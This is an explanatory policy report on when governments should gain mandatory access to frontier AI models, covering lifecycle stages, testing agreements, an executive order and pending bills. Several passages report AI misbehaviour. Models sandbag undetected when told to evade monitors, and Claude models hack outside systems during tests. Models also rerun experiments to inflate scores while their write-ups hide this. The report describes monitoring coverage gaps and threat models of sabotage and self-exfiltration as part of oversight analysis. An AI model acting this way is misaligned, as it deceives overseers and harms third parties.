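# When mandatory government access to an AI model should begin: training, internal use or public release

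## The stages of a model's life and the kinds of government access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them. Governments want to examine these models because abilities that are useful for programming or biology can also help someone break into a network or make a weapon, and because a company is not a neutral judge of its own product. So far, American and British officials have mostly tested models at the companies' invitation. Some proposals would replace this arrangement with mandatory access, which would legally require companies to let the state examine their models.

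A duty to give the government access to a model needs a trigger, meaning the event or threshold at which the duty begins. Lawmakers could set the trigger during training, when the company starts using the model for its own work, or shortly before release. These points can be months apart, and in that time the model changes and may already be doing a good deal of work.

### From pre-training to public release

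A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training sets them. In pre-training, the first stage, thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant.

During training, the company saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which engineers can load and test like a finished model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists checkpoints among the evidence that an auditor should be able to inspect. Engineers can learn little about the final model from an early checkpoint, but quite a lot from a later one. For example, Anthropic wrote in the April 2026 system card (a published safety report) for its Claude Mythos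 Preview model that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities.

Post-training turns the raw model into something people can use. Engineers fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour, then use reinforcement learning to reward successful answers and actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. Post-training also teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it harder for later testers to find out what the model can do. Companies therefore keep "helpful-only" versions without these safeguards to measure raw ability.

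The next stage on most diagrams is safety testing, in which staff and outside experts measure dangerous skills, try to get around the safeguards and look for signs that the model deceives people or oversteps its instructions. In practice, much of this testing happens earlier. Anthropic, for example, tests several checkpoints of a model and bases its final judgement on both the release candidates and the trend during training.

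Internal use means that the company that built a model uses it for real work, before or without releasing it. Laws and papers often call this "internal deployment", which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The work includes writing the company's code, running experiments and generating training data for other models. The company often gives the model broader permissions than customers ever will. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) mentions permission to read private codebases and launch training runs.

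In a partner release, the company gives a few chosen outside organisations access to the model before the general public. In a public release, it offers the model to customers or the public as a service or as downloadable weights. The interval between the two can be very short. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The two releases can also happen at the same time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are forms of one model, both released in September 2026. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

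Some models are never released, so a duty to provide access that begins at release would never apply to them. Anthropic has used an unreleased model, which it calls "Model 2", heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described the model as one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and evaluates.

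### Why the stages overlap

The stages listed above can overlap. Hundreds of engineers can use a frontier model every day while others are still changing its weights. Kwon and Casper trace the idea of separate, sequential stages to product regulation, which assumes that development and deployment happen at different times and that obligations should begin when a product reaches the market. The first assumption holds for cars, which leave the factory before anyone drives them.

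Anthropic appears to have continued training Mythos Preview after employees started using it. The company opened what it called the "first early version" to its staff on 24 February 2026, while nearly all the test results in the system card come from the final snapshot. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning on pre-release models for several weeks and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. The company had to supervise training and internal use at the same time.

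Developers also use models to help train other models. OpenAI told Axios that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. The internal use of one model is then part of the next model's development, so a rule that exempts "research" and covers "use" has to divide a single activity into exempt and covered parts.

A law can still tie the trigger to something observable, such as the first day that more than a set number of employees can use the model. But that date will be somewhat arbitrary, and the model officials examine then may differ from the one employees are using a month later.

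### An illustrative timeline

To compare triggers it helps to have one set of dates. The following timeline is invented. It describes no actual model.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Training starts |
| 90 | The first checkpoint worth testing exists |
| 120 | Pre-training ends |
| 150 | Broad internal use starts |
| 195 | Partner release |
| 225 | Public release |

Post-training has no end date in the table because it can continue after day 150, alongside internal use. Safety testing has no row of its own for a similar reason.

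The later intervals are realistic in length. Broad internal use precedes partner release by 45 days here. For Mythos Preview the gap was 42 days, from 24 February to the announcement on 7 April. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* to show that companies work with their best models for weeks or months before anyone else does. They estimate that the internal period for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) was roughly six months, and think that more recent models have probably had shorter ones. The 30 days between partner release and public release are long compared with Astra, and Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The dates before day 150 are rougher guesses.

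On these dates the model spends 75 days, a third of the whole period, in broad internal use before the public can touch it.

### Four things a government can get

"Access" covers several arrangements that differ a great deal in what officials learn.

The most modest kind of access is notice that a model exists, or that a company is about to train one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Officials learn nothing from notice about what a model can do, but the other kinds of access may depend on it. Outsiders can learn about a model on the market from user reports, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny, but they have no such evidence of a model used only inside a company. Kwon and Casper point out that officials could request code, data and weights under a US bill, the Artificial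 Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, but would first have to know which company to ask.

The next kind of access is to documents and test results. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports on the risks of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act) must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models. The company selects all of this information. Delaney and colleagues find that developers keep significant discretion over the contents, especially under the two state laws. Kwon and Casper add that regulators in California and New York receive summaries of risk without the underlying evaluation data or any independent way to check them.

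A government that can test the model itself no longer has to rely on the company's choice of questions. Two public bodies do most of this testing in the United States and Britain.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order. By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its agreements with companies use the old name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research.

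The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and put more weight on security, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

How much such testing reveals depends on which version of the model the company hands over. Under the agreements that CAISI signed in May 2026, developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. The examiner can then measure abilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide. The model may also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its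 monitors, the model was able to underperform in evaluations without detection. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is better evidence of what it can do than of how it behaves unprompted. Still, the possibility of undetected underperformance makes a low score in a government test weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

The fourth kind of access is presence inside the company. An official on the premises could watch how staff use a model, read the monitoring logs and ask why a test result changed between two checkpoints. Kwon and Casper compare this to American nuclear inspectors, who work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. The nearest equivalent in AI is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works continuously inside a developer and has access similar to an employee's. Presence is the most revealing kind of access and also the most intrusive.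 It partly removes the question of timing, because an inspector who is already in the building does not need a new trigger for every model.

### Access and the power to block

A right to examine a model is separate from a right to delay or forbid it. An official can have full use of a model for a month, conclude that it is dangerous and still have no legal power to stop its release. AISI has worked under roughly these conditions. techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, reported that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe".

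The two powers are easy to confuse because one can grow into the other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says openly that a duty to give notice of a training run could later become a mandatory risk assessment, and eventually a requirement for approval before the run starts. Companies that resist a mild duty of notice may have that path in mind. Both ideas were in the news within a day of each other in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Trump administration was reportedly considering "pre-clearance" of new models, which would be a power to block them. The Commerce Department then announced testing agreements, which did not give it that power.

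A pure access rule can still slow a company down. Suppose a law gives the state an access window, a period before a fixed event when it can test the model. The law sets this window at 30 days before public release. On the invented timeline, the company must hand the model over by day 195. If it does so that day and is ready to release the model on day 210, it must still wait until day 225, even if officials find nothing wrong.

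### Voluntary access so far

CAISI and AISI both get access to models through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These brought the number of companies to five, including Anthropic and OpenAI, whose 2024 agreements had been renegotiated. The agreements cover tests both before and after public release. AISI attributes its early access to collaboration with the companies.

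American policy kept to this pattern through the autumn of 2026. The White House framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. So are the safety commitments that six companies signed at the end of September, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*. Voluntary access has produced real testing, and it may give officials access earlier than a cautious statute would. But the company decides which model and version to offer, and when, and it is least willing to show the models a government would most want to see.

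### Three possible starting points

If the duty became mandatory, on which day should it start?

Starting access during training would give officials the longest notice. They could learn of the training run on day 0 or earlier and begin their own tests on day 90, while the company can still change its plans cheaply. However, they would be testing an unfinished model and looking into the part of the business that companies guard most closely.

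Access could also begin at internal use, day 150 on the timeline. The case for this trigger is that, as Stix and colleagues argue, the most advanced systems will exist and do consequential work inside companies first. It would cover a model like Model 2. However, internal use begins out of public view, and the company would have a large say in determining when it had begun.

Access shortly before release is closest to present practice, and Executive Order 14409 in the United States also focuses on this stage. Officials would examine a model close to the version the public will get, and a company cannot easily conceal a product launch. By then, however, the model may have been in use inside the company for weeks. A rule would also have to define "release". A 30-day window counted back from partner release opens on day 165, while one counted back from public release opens on day 195, when the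 partners already have the model.

A law could start different kinds of access at different stages. It could require notice before training, documents when internal use begins, and a working copy for government tests before any outsider gets the model.

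## What happens inside a company before a model is released

In the cases on record, developers used their newest models before release, with wide permissions, on some of the company's most sensitive tasks. The case for starting government access before release depends on this internal use. If a model sat unused between the end of training and the launch, officials could wait for the release version and lose very little.

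### How long the internal period lasts

Companies publish few dates, so outsiders can't reliably calculate the average time a model spends inside a company before release. The longest estimate for a model that was later released is still about six months, for GPT-4.

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates of any recent case. The company opened it to staff 42 days before announcing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives the period as "at least six weeks". "At least" is correct because a smaller group may have had the model before it was opened to staff, and the 42 days would not include that time.

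Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so the period of purely internal use has no end date. The company's August risk report describes the situation on 15 July 2026, when staff were already using the model heavily. The public learned of it on 14 August, so outsiders did not know for at least 30 days that Anthropic's most capable model existed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had also built a weaker related model, Model 1.

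Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model it had released by then, but a smaller step than the one to Mythos Preview. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), points to the results of CoBench, an internal test in which a model has to find the root cause of research problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

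Caution about release can prolong internal use. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios. If employees keep using a model during such a delay, the public is protected from malicious customers, but the model goes longer without outside scrutiny. Stix and colleagues expect competition to prolong internal use too, because a company that believes its best model gives it a research lead has a reason to keep the model to itself, possibly for the model's whole working life. Model 2 appears to fit that pattern, though Anthropic's explanation is that it trains many exploratory versions, and Mowshowitz thinks the model may simply be specialised for internal work.

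### What the models do in that time

Inside a company, AI models mostly write software. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic listed the internal uses of Mythos Preview as coding, data generation and other "agentic" tasks, in which a model uses software tools to carry out many steps on its own. Staff use Model 2 for much the same tasks.

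Claude models also check much of this work. In Mowshowitz's account of the August risk report, Claude Opus 4.8 reviews proposed code changes, and he infers that humans no longer do most of the reviewing. Two Claude models monitor how staff and their agents use the others. A Mythos model screens reinforcement learning environments for tasks that would reward a model for seeking power. An unreleased model at Anthropic therefore works inside a system that other Claude models help supervise, and several checks could miss the same problem if the models share a blind spot.

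### How the internal version differs

The version of a model that customers use refuses many dangerous requests, and its interface meters and logs each call. Kwon and Casper describe how internal versions can differ. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions for research, where a model that never refuses is more useful. Some internal systems can modify experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems, whereas a public chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers. Employees with the right permissions can also rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools.

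A company can remove a model's safeguards without unusual engineering. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model, as are the later 5.1 pair, but Anthropic explained that Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI supplied both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for an outside evaluation in June 2026, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. A government that examines only the version customers use therefore learns little about the risks of the version staff have.

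The group of people with looser access is also sometimes large. Anthropic pays outside workers to rate its models' answers, and from May 2025 to April 2026 its bioweapons filters did not screen their exchanges. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

A developer can rely on monitoring instead of refusals. Anthropic's main system reviews records of internal use after the fact. Coverage is much higher for the most common coding tools than elsewhere. One monitor reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a coding agent might take a consequential action, while the rate for some other internal traffic is 0.2%. Researchers then review about 50 of the most worrying records by hand each week. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict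 some of the gaps in coverage, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off.

Anthropic also reviews a model before staff get it, though this review is much shorter than the one before public release. It is mostly a discussion among senior people, based largely on evidence from older checkpoints. For Model 2, the company added a limited trial in the parts of the business with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but argues that if internal use poses the greatest danger, the main review should come before staff start using the model.

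### How harm can arise before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, simply because a company possesses or runs it. Testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR considered pre-release tests of AI models probably necessary, but it also wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

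Theft is the danger that starts earliest. Weights are files, and someone who copies them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's filters and monitors. METR points out that this risk is unusually hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a public service or tell its staff to stop using a model, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. On the invented timeline in the previous section, the risk begins around day 90, with the first checkpoint worth testing. Officials could test that checkpoint to learn how much a theft would matter, but they would have to inspect the company's security to learn how likely a theft was. They could do that inspection without running the model.

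Employees can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it. An employee might plan a crime with a version that never refuses requests, or secretly change a research system's instructions to serve a private end. Kwon and Casper add that a badly written instruction can do similar damage by accident. Stix and colleagues also see a danger from the company itself. In their scenario, AI systems speed up research so much that one firm gains enormous economic and political power before anyone outside notices, and democratic institutions can no longer check it. This is the most speculative of the dangers, and a capability test would be a poor way to detect it because officials would need to know how much of the company's work the model was doing.

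The model itself may also act against its developer's intentions. METR's examples are an AI agent that sabotages research, copies its own weights to outside computers, or persuades or coerces people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training, before anyone has given the model a job. Anthropic's August risk report lists eight such pathways, which the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* groups in pairs. A model could:

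- undermine safety research, by holding back effort or by active sabotage;
- help later misaligned models, by planting flaws in code or in training data;
- escape control, by copying itself out or by running unnoticed on the company's own machines;
- interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

The first three pairs can occur without customers. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm of this kind more likely to come from internal use than from external use, because customers probably use the models less and for more conservative tasks. By Anthropic's own analysis, then, an examination timed to public release comes after the riskier use has begun.

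The last danger is a loop in which each model helps build the next by writing code, generating data and running experiments. Each successor arrives sooner than it otherwise would and is better at the same work. Even if every model in the chain behaves well, models may improve faster than companies and governments can test them. If one behaves badly, the damage can carry over to later models. Stix and colleagues describe a company that unknowingly entrusts its research to a "scheming" system, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system gains access and resources through its ordinary work, and might even be doing the work of the safety researchers who would have caught it.

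Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by the automation of research, as an early warning. It is most concerned about a far more extreme scenario, in which progress within a year equals the gain from multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion. Even a doubling would matter for the timing of access. If a model doubled the pace of research from day 150 of the invented timeline, when broad internal use starts, the company would make 150 days of progress at the old pace in the 75 days before public release. Officials who first saw the model at release could examine it thoroughly and still know nothing about the successor it had helped build.

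### The hacking incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed five incidents in which Claude models acted without permission on real computer systems or the live internet. These incidents are the best evidence so far that a model can harm outsiders while it is still being tested.

| Disclosed | Model | What it was doing | How it reached the internet |
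|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July (three incidents) | Claude models, one of them unreleased | Hacking evaluations built by an outside partner | A configuration error |
| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 | AISI's own hacking tests | AISI connected it on purpose |
| 9 September | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January | A hacking evaluation built by the same partner | A configuration error |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to third parties' systems during a partner's tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but the models were connected to the real internet. As is normal in such tests, they ran without the safeguards against hacking that released models have. Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated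 reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

All five incidents happened in testing. None shows a model attacking strangers during ordinary work for staff, so they only indirectly support the argument about internal use. They do show that a model can be dangerous before internal use begins. A duty that began on the first day of broad internal use could miss an accident during testing of an earlier checkpoint.

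The AISI case complicates the argument for early government access. A state body ran the test with safeguards off and a live connection, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Earlier testing by officials would reveal dangerous abilities sooner, but it would also mean running unfinished models without safeguards more often. A statute that requires such tests should probably also set rules for the test environment.

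The way the January incident came to light supports giving governments access to a company's logs. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records and missed the incident. Staff found the relevant records in August, seven months later, while assembling material to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR's request for the logs helped expose the incident before METR had read them, whereas a government testing only a copy of the finished model would not have learned of it.

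A separate episode at OpenAI ended in a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mowshowitz describes most of the harm as incidental and mentions a corruption of the training pipeline, which would mean that at least part of the trouble occurred during training. The events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies later slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety.

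### Reasons to doubt the urgency

None of this was a catastrophe, and the people who have looked most closely do not think one was near. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that judgement for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026), and their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July.

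The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training good behaviour, and they doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but removed nothing.

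If METR is right, a government did not need early access to the July models to prevent a disaster. But limited capability protects less as models improve, and the other protections are not yet ready to replace it. Officials would then urgently need to find out how capable the newest internal model is, and to find out before staff gave it wide permissions.

It is getting harder to measure what a new model can do. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing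 fast and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic has the same problem with its own tests, and wrote in the August report that the most concrete ones "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much can depend on access. Anthropic had concluded that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not doubled the pace. The evaluators, who had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public learned this nearly four months after the date in question, which is a long delay for an early warning.

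The strongest evidence against a fast loop is a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Two models had to invent a new post-training technique. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

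GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its technique also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers corrected for this. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and warns that most benchmarks of AI research cover narrow tasks with easily checked results.

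These results make it less likely that a model could soon run the whole loop without people, which weakens the case for intrusive access at the start of training. A slower version is still possible, because a model that cannot invent a new training method can still write most of the code and generate the data that people use to build the next model. Epoch AI's test also covers only one invention, and Epoch AI stresses that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

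They found that both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and the models' own records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that uses models internally and relies on such write-ups may misjudge its own research, including its safety research, and officials who receive only the company's summary would make the same mistake.

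The models outsiders can test also lag behind those used inside the company. Fable 5 was the general-use version of the model behind Mythos 5, and Model 2 had beaten Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own research test. When Epoch AI published its result in October, Anthropic's staff had been using Model 2 for at least twelve weeks.

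## Access that begins shortly before release

The most common design for government access sets the start of access by counting back from a release date. The choice of release matters at least as much as the length of the access window. On the hypothetical timeline, a 45-day window before public release opens on day 180, while a 30-day window before partner release opens on day 165.

The United States has a voluntary scheme for government access shortly before release, and several bills in Congress would make access compulsory. Some of those bills would also apply inside the company before release, so they only partly fit this category.

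### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The voluntary scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its provisions on frontier models address only the risk of hacking. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the American signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a test and a framework for working with developers.

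A model counts as a "covered frontier model" if it scores above a certain threshold on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Because the process is classified, a developer may be unable to work out alone whether its model qualifies, though the agencies can share their assessments "as appropriate". The scheme would not cover a model with ordinary hacking skills, even if it had an alarming knowledge of virology.

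Under the framework, developers can let the government examine covered models for "up to 30 days" before their planned release to other trusted partners. Developers can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the models early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

"Up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still comply with the order. The days are also counted back from the company's planned release to partners, and that date can change. The public usually gets the model after the partners do, so it waits longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. On the invented timeline, officials would have the model 60 days before the public did.

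In May, Trump abandoned a draft with a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If those 90 days had been counted back from partner release, access on the invented timeline would have begun on day 105, before pre-training ended and 45 days before staff had broad use of the model. On the same timeline, the cut to 30 days moved the start of access from training to the middle of internal use.

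Access could begin earlier under the order, because developers can consult the government about whether models "under development" meet the designation. Officials can hardly judge that without results from the model, so a consultation would probably involve some testing, or at least test data, before the 30-day window opened. The text doesn't limit how early this can happen, so a company could share a checkpoint from the middle of training, though it could also choose to share nothing.

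The order's section on frontier models ends with a clause stating that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause stops officials from reading a licensing power into the section, but it does not remove powers they hold under other laws, and it cannot bind Congress.

### How voluntary the scheme has been

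Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. On 12 June it directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it had to switch off both models for everyone. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. After private negotiations, a set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. A press release from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), sets out the sequence.

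Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration.

The directive was an export control on models already in use, so it did not apply the order's testing scheme. It still affects how free a company is to decline the invitation, because a developer deciding whether to offer officials a model before release now knows that the government can take it off the market afterwards at a few hours' notice.

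In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration which officials evaluate models and how a company could contest a decision. They also asked about the legal basis for officials to request changes, formally or informally, while raising the possibility of export controls. If officials make such requests, a scheme with no licensing requirement could work much like a licensing scheme, except that people outside the government and the company would not know the conditions.

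The agencies completed the framework in August, but secrecy has made it hard to judge. Many details of the process were confidential early that month, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News, so outsiders could not tell whether companies had promised the full 30 days or what would happen if a test went badly.

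In September the US government also asked that its agencies test new models before Britain's AISI does, so the two governments would have to take turns within the same short period. If the US agencies use their full 30 days before partner release, AISI can start testing only when the partners get the model, unless the company gives the US agencies access earlier than the order provides for.

### The compulsory bills

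Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, S. 5061, is the clearest example of mandatory access shortly before release. The bill would require a provider to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 calendar days before the provider "introduces" it "into interstate or foreign commerce". The law firm King & Spalding says in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that Warner's AI and data centre proposals would together include the first federal mandate for access before release.

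The bill does not define "introduction into commerce". Its headings refer to "public release", and its register covers models available to the public, which suggests that the 21 days are counted back from the public launch. But giving a partner paid early access is surely commerce too, and if that counts, the deadline comes a month earlier on the hypothetical timeline. Neither reading easily covers purely internal use.

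Coverage depends on a model's abilities rather than computing power. A model is a frontier model if it "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the evaluations used to apply that definition. A company would therefore have to test its model well before the 21-day mark to learn whether the model is covered.

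The NSA could not stop the release. King & Spalding note that the bill does not require the provider to delay release until testing is finished or to fix problems discovered during testing. The agency shares guidance, which the provider may ignore.

The penalty for withholding access is at least $100,000 for each day the model is on the market without that guidance. Three weeks at the minimum rate would cost $2.1 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on AI. A company in breach gets seven days' notice, and to avoid the fine it must both withdraw the model from sale and give the NSA access, which is harsher than the fine itself.

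Warner also backed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, the AI Safety Board bill, which has a 45-day window. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection does not show how a majority would have voted.

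An older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, comes from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. According to Legisletter's summary, it would have the Energy Department set up a mandatory evaluation programme within 90 days of enactment and would fine companies that do not comply at least $1 million a day. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a model that only employees use is not deployed.

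Kwon and Casper describe officials' power under the bill to request code, data and weights. Officials need not wait for a launch to use this power, even though that definition seems to limit the bill to releases. The Energy Department could in principle ask for a model that the developer's staff were already using. A large AI bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes an evaluation programme of the same name and requires participation.

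The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, fits this group even less well. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four other members, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In the July text, to "deploy" is to "make a frontier model available in interstate or foreign commerce to a third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Releasing a model to partners would normally count as deployment. But deployment only triggers a duty to publish a report on the model by the day of release, and officials do not get a working copy.

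The July text would give access to private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain one. The verifier could ask for access to records, staff and systems at any time, and its duties expressly cover the risks of internal use. It would report to the department at least every six months. Developers in a lower tier, starting at $1 billion in AI spending, would send the department summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months.

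Unlike any of the release rules, the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A provisional order would last 45 days. The July text would therefore let the government halt a model at any stage, but the government would depend on other people's reports to know when it should.

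In the summer, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, pushed for new language on containing models and for a committee session in September to amend the bill, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A containment rule would apply to testing and internal use, so it would move the bill further from an approach based on release.

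Other compulsory proposals include Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a provision from the Massachusetts Senate. State rules might not last, since the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would go well beyond access by letting the federal government block unsafe models.

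King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

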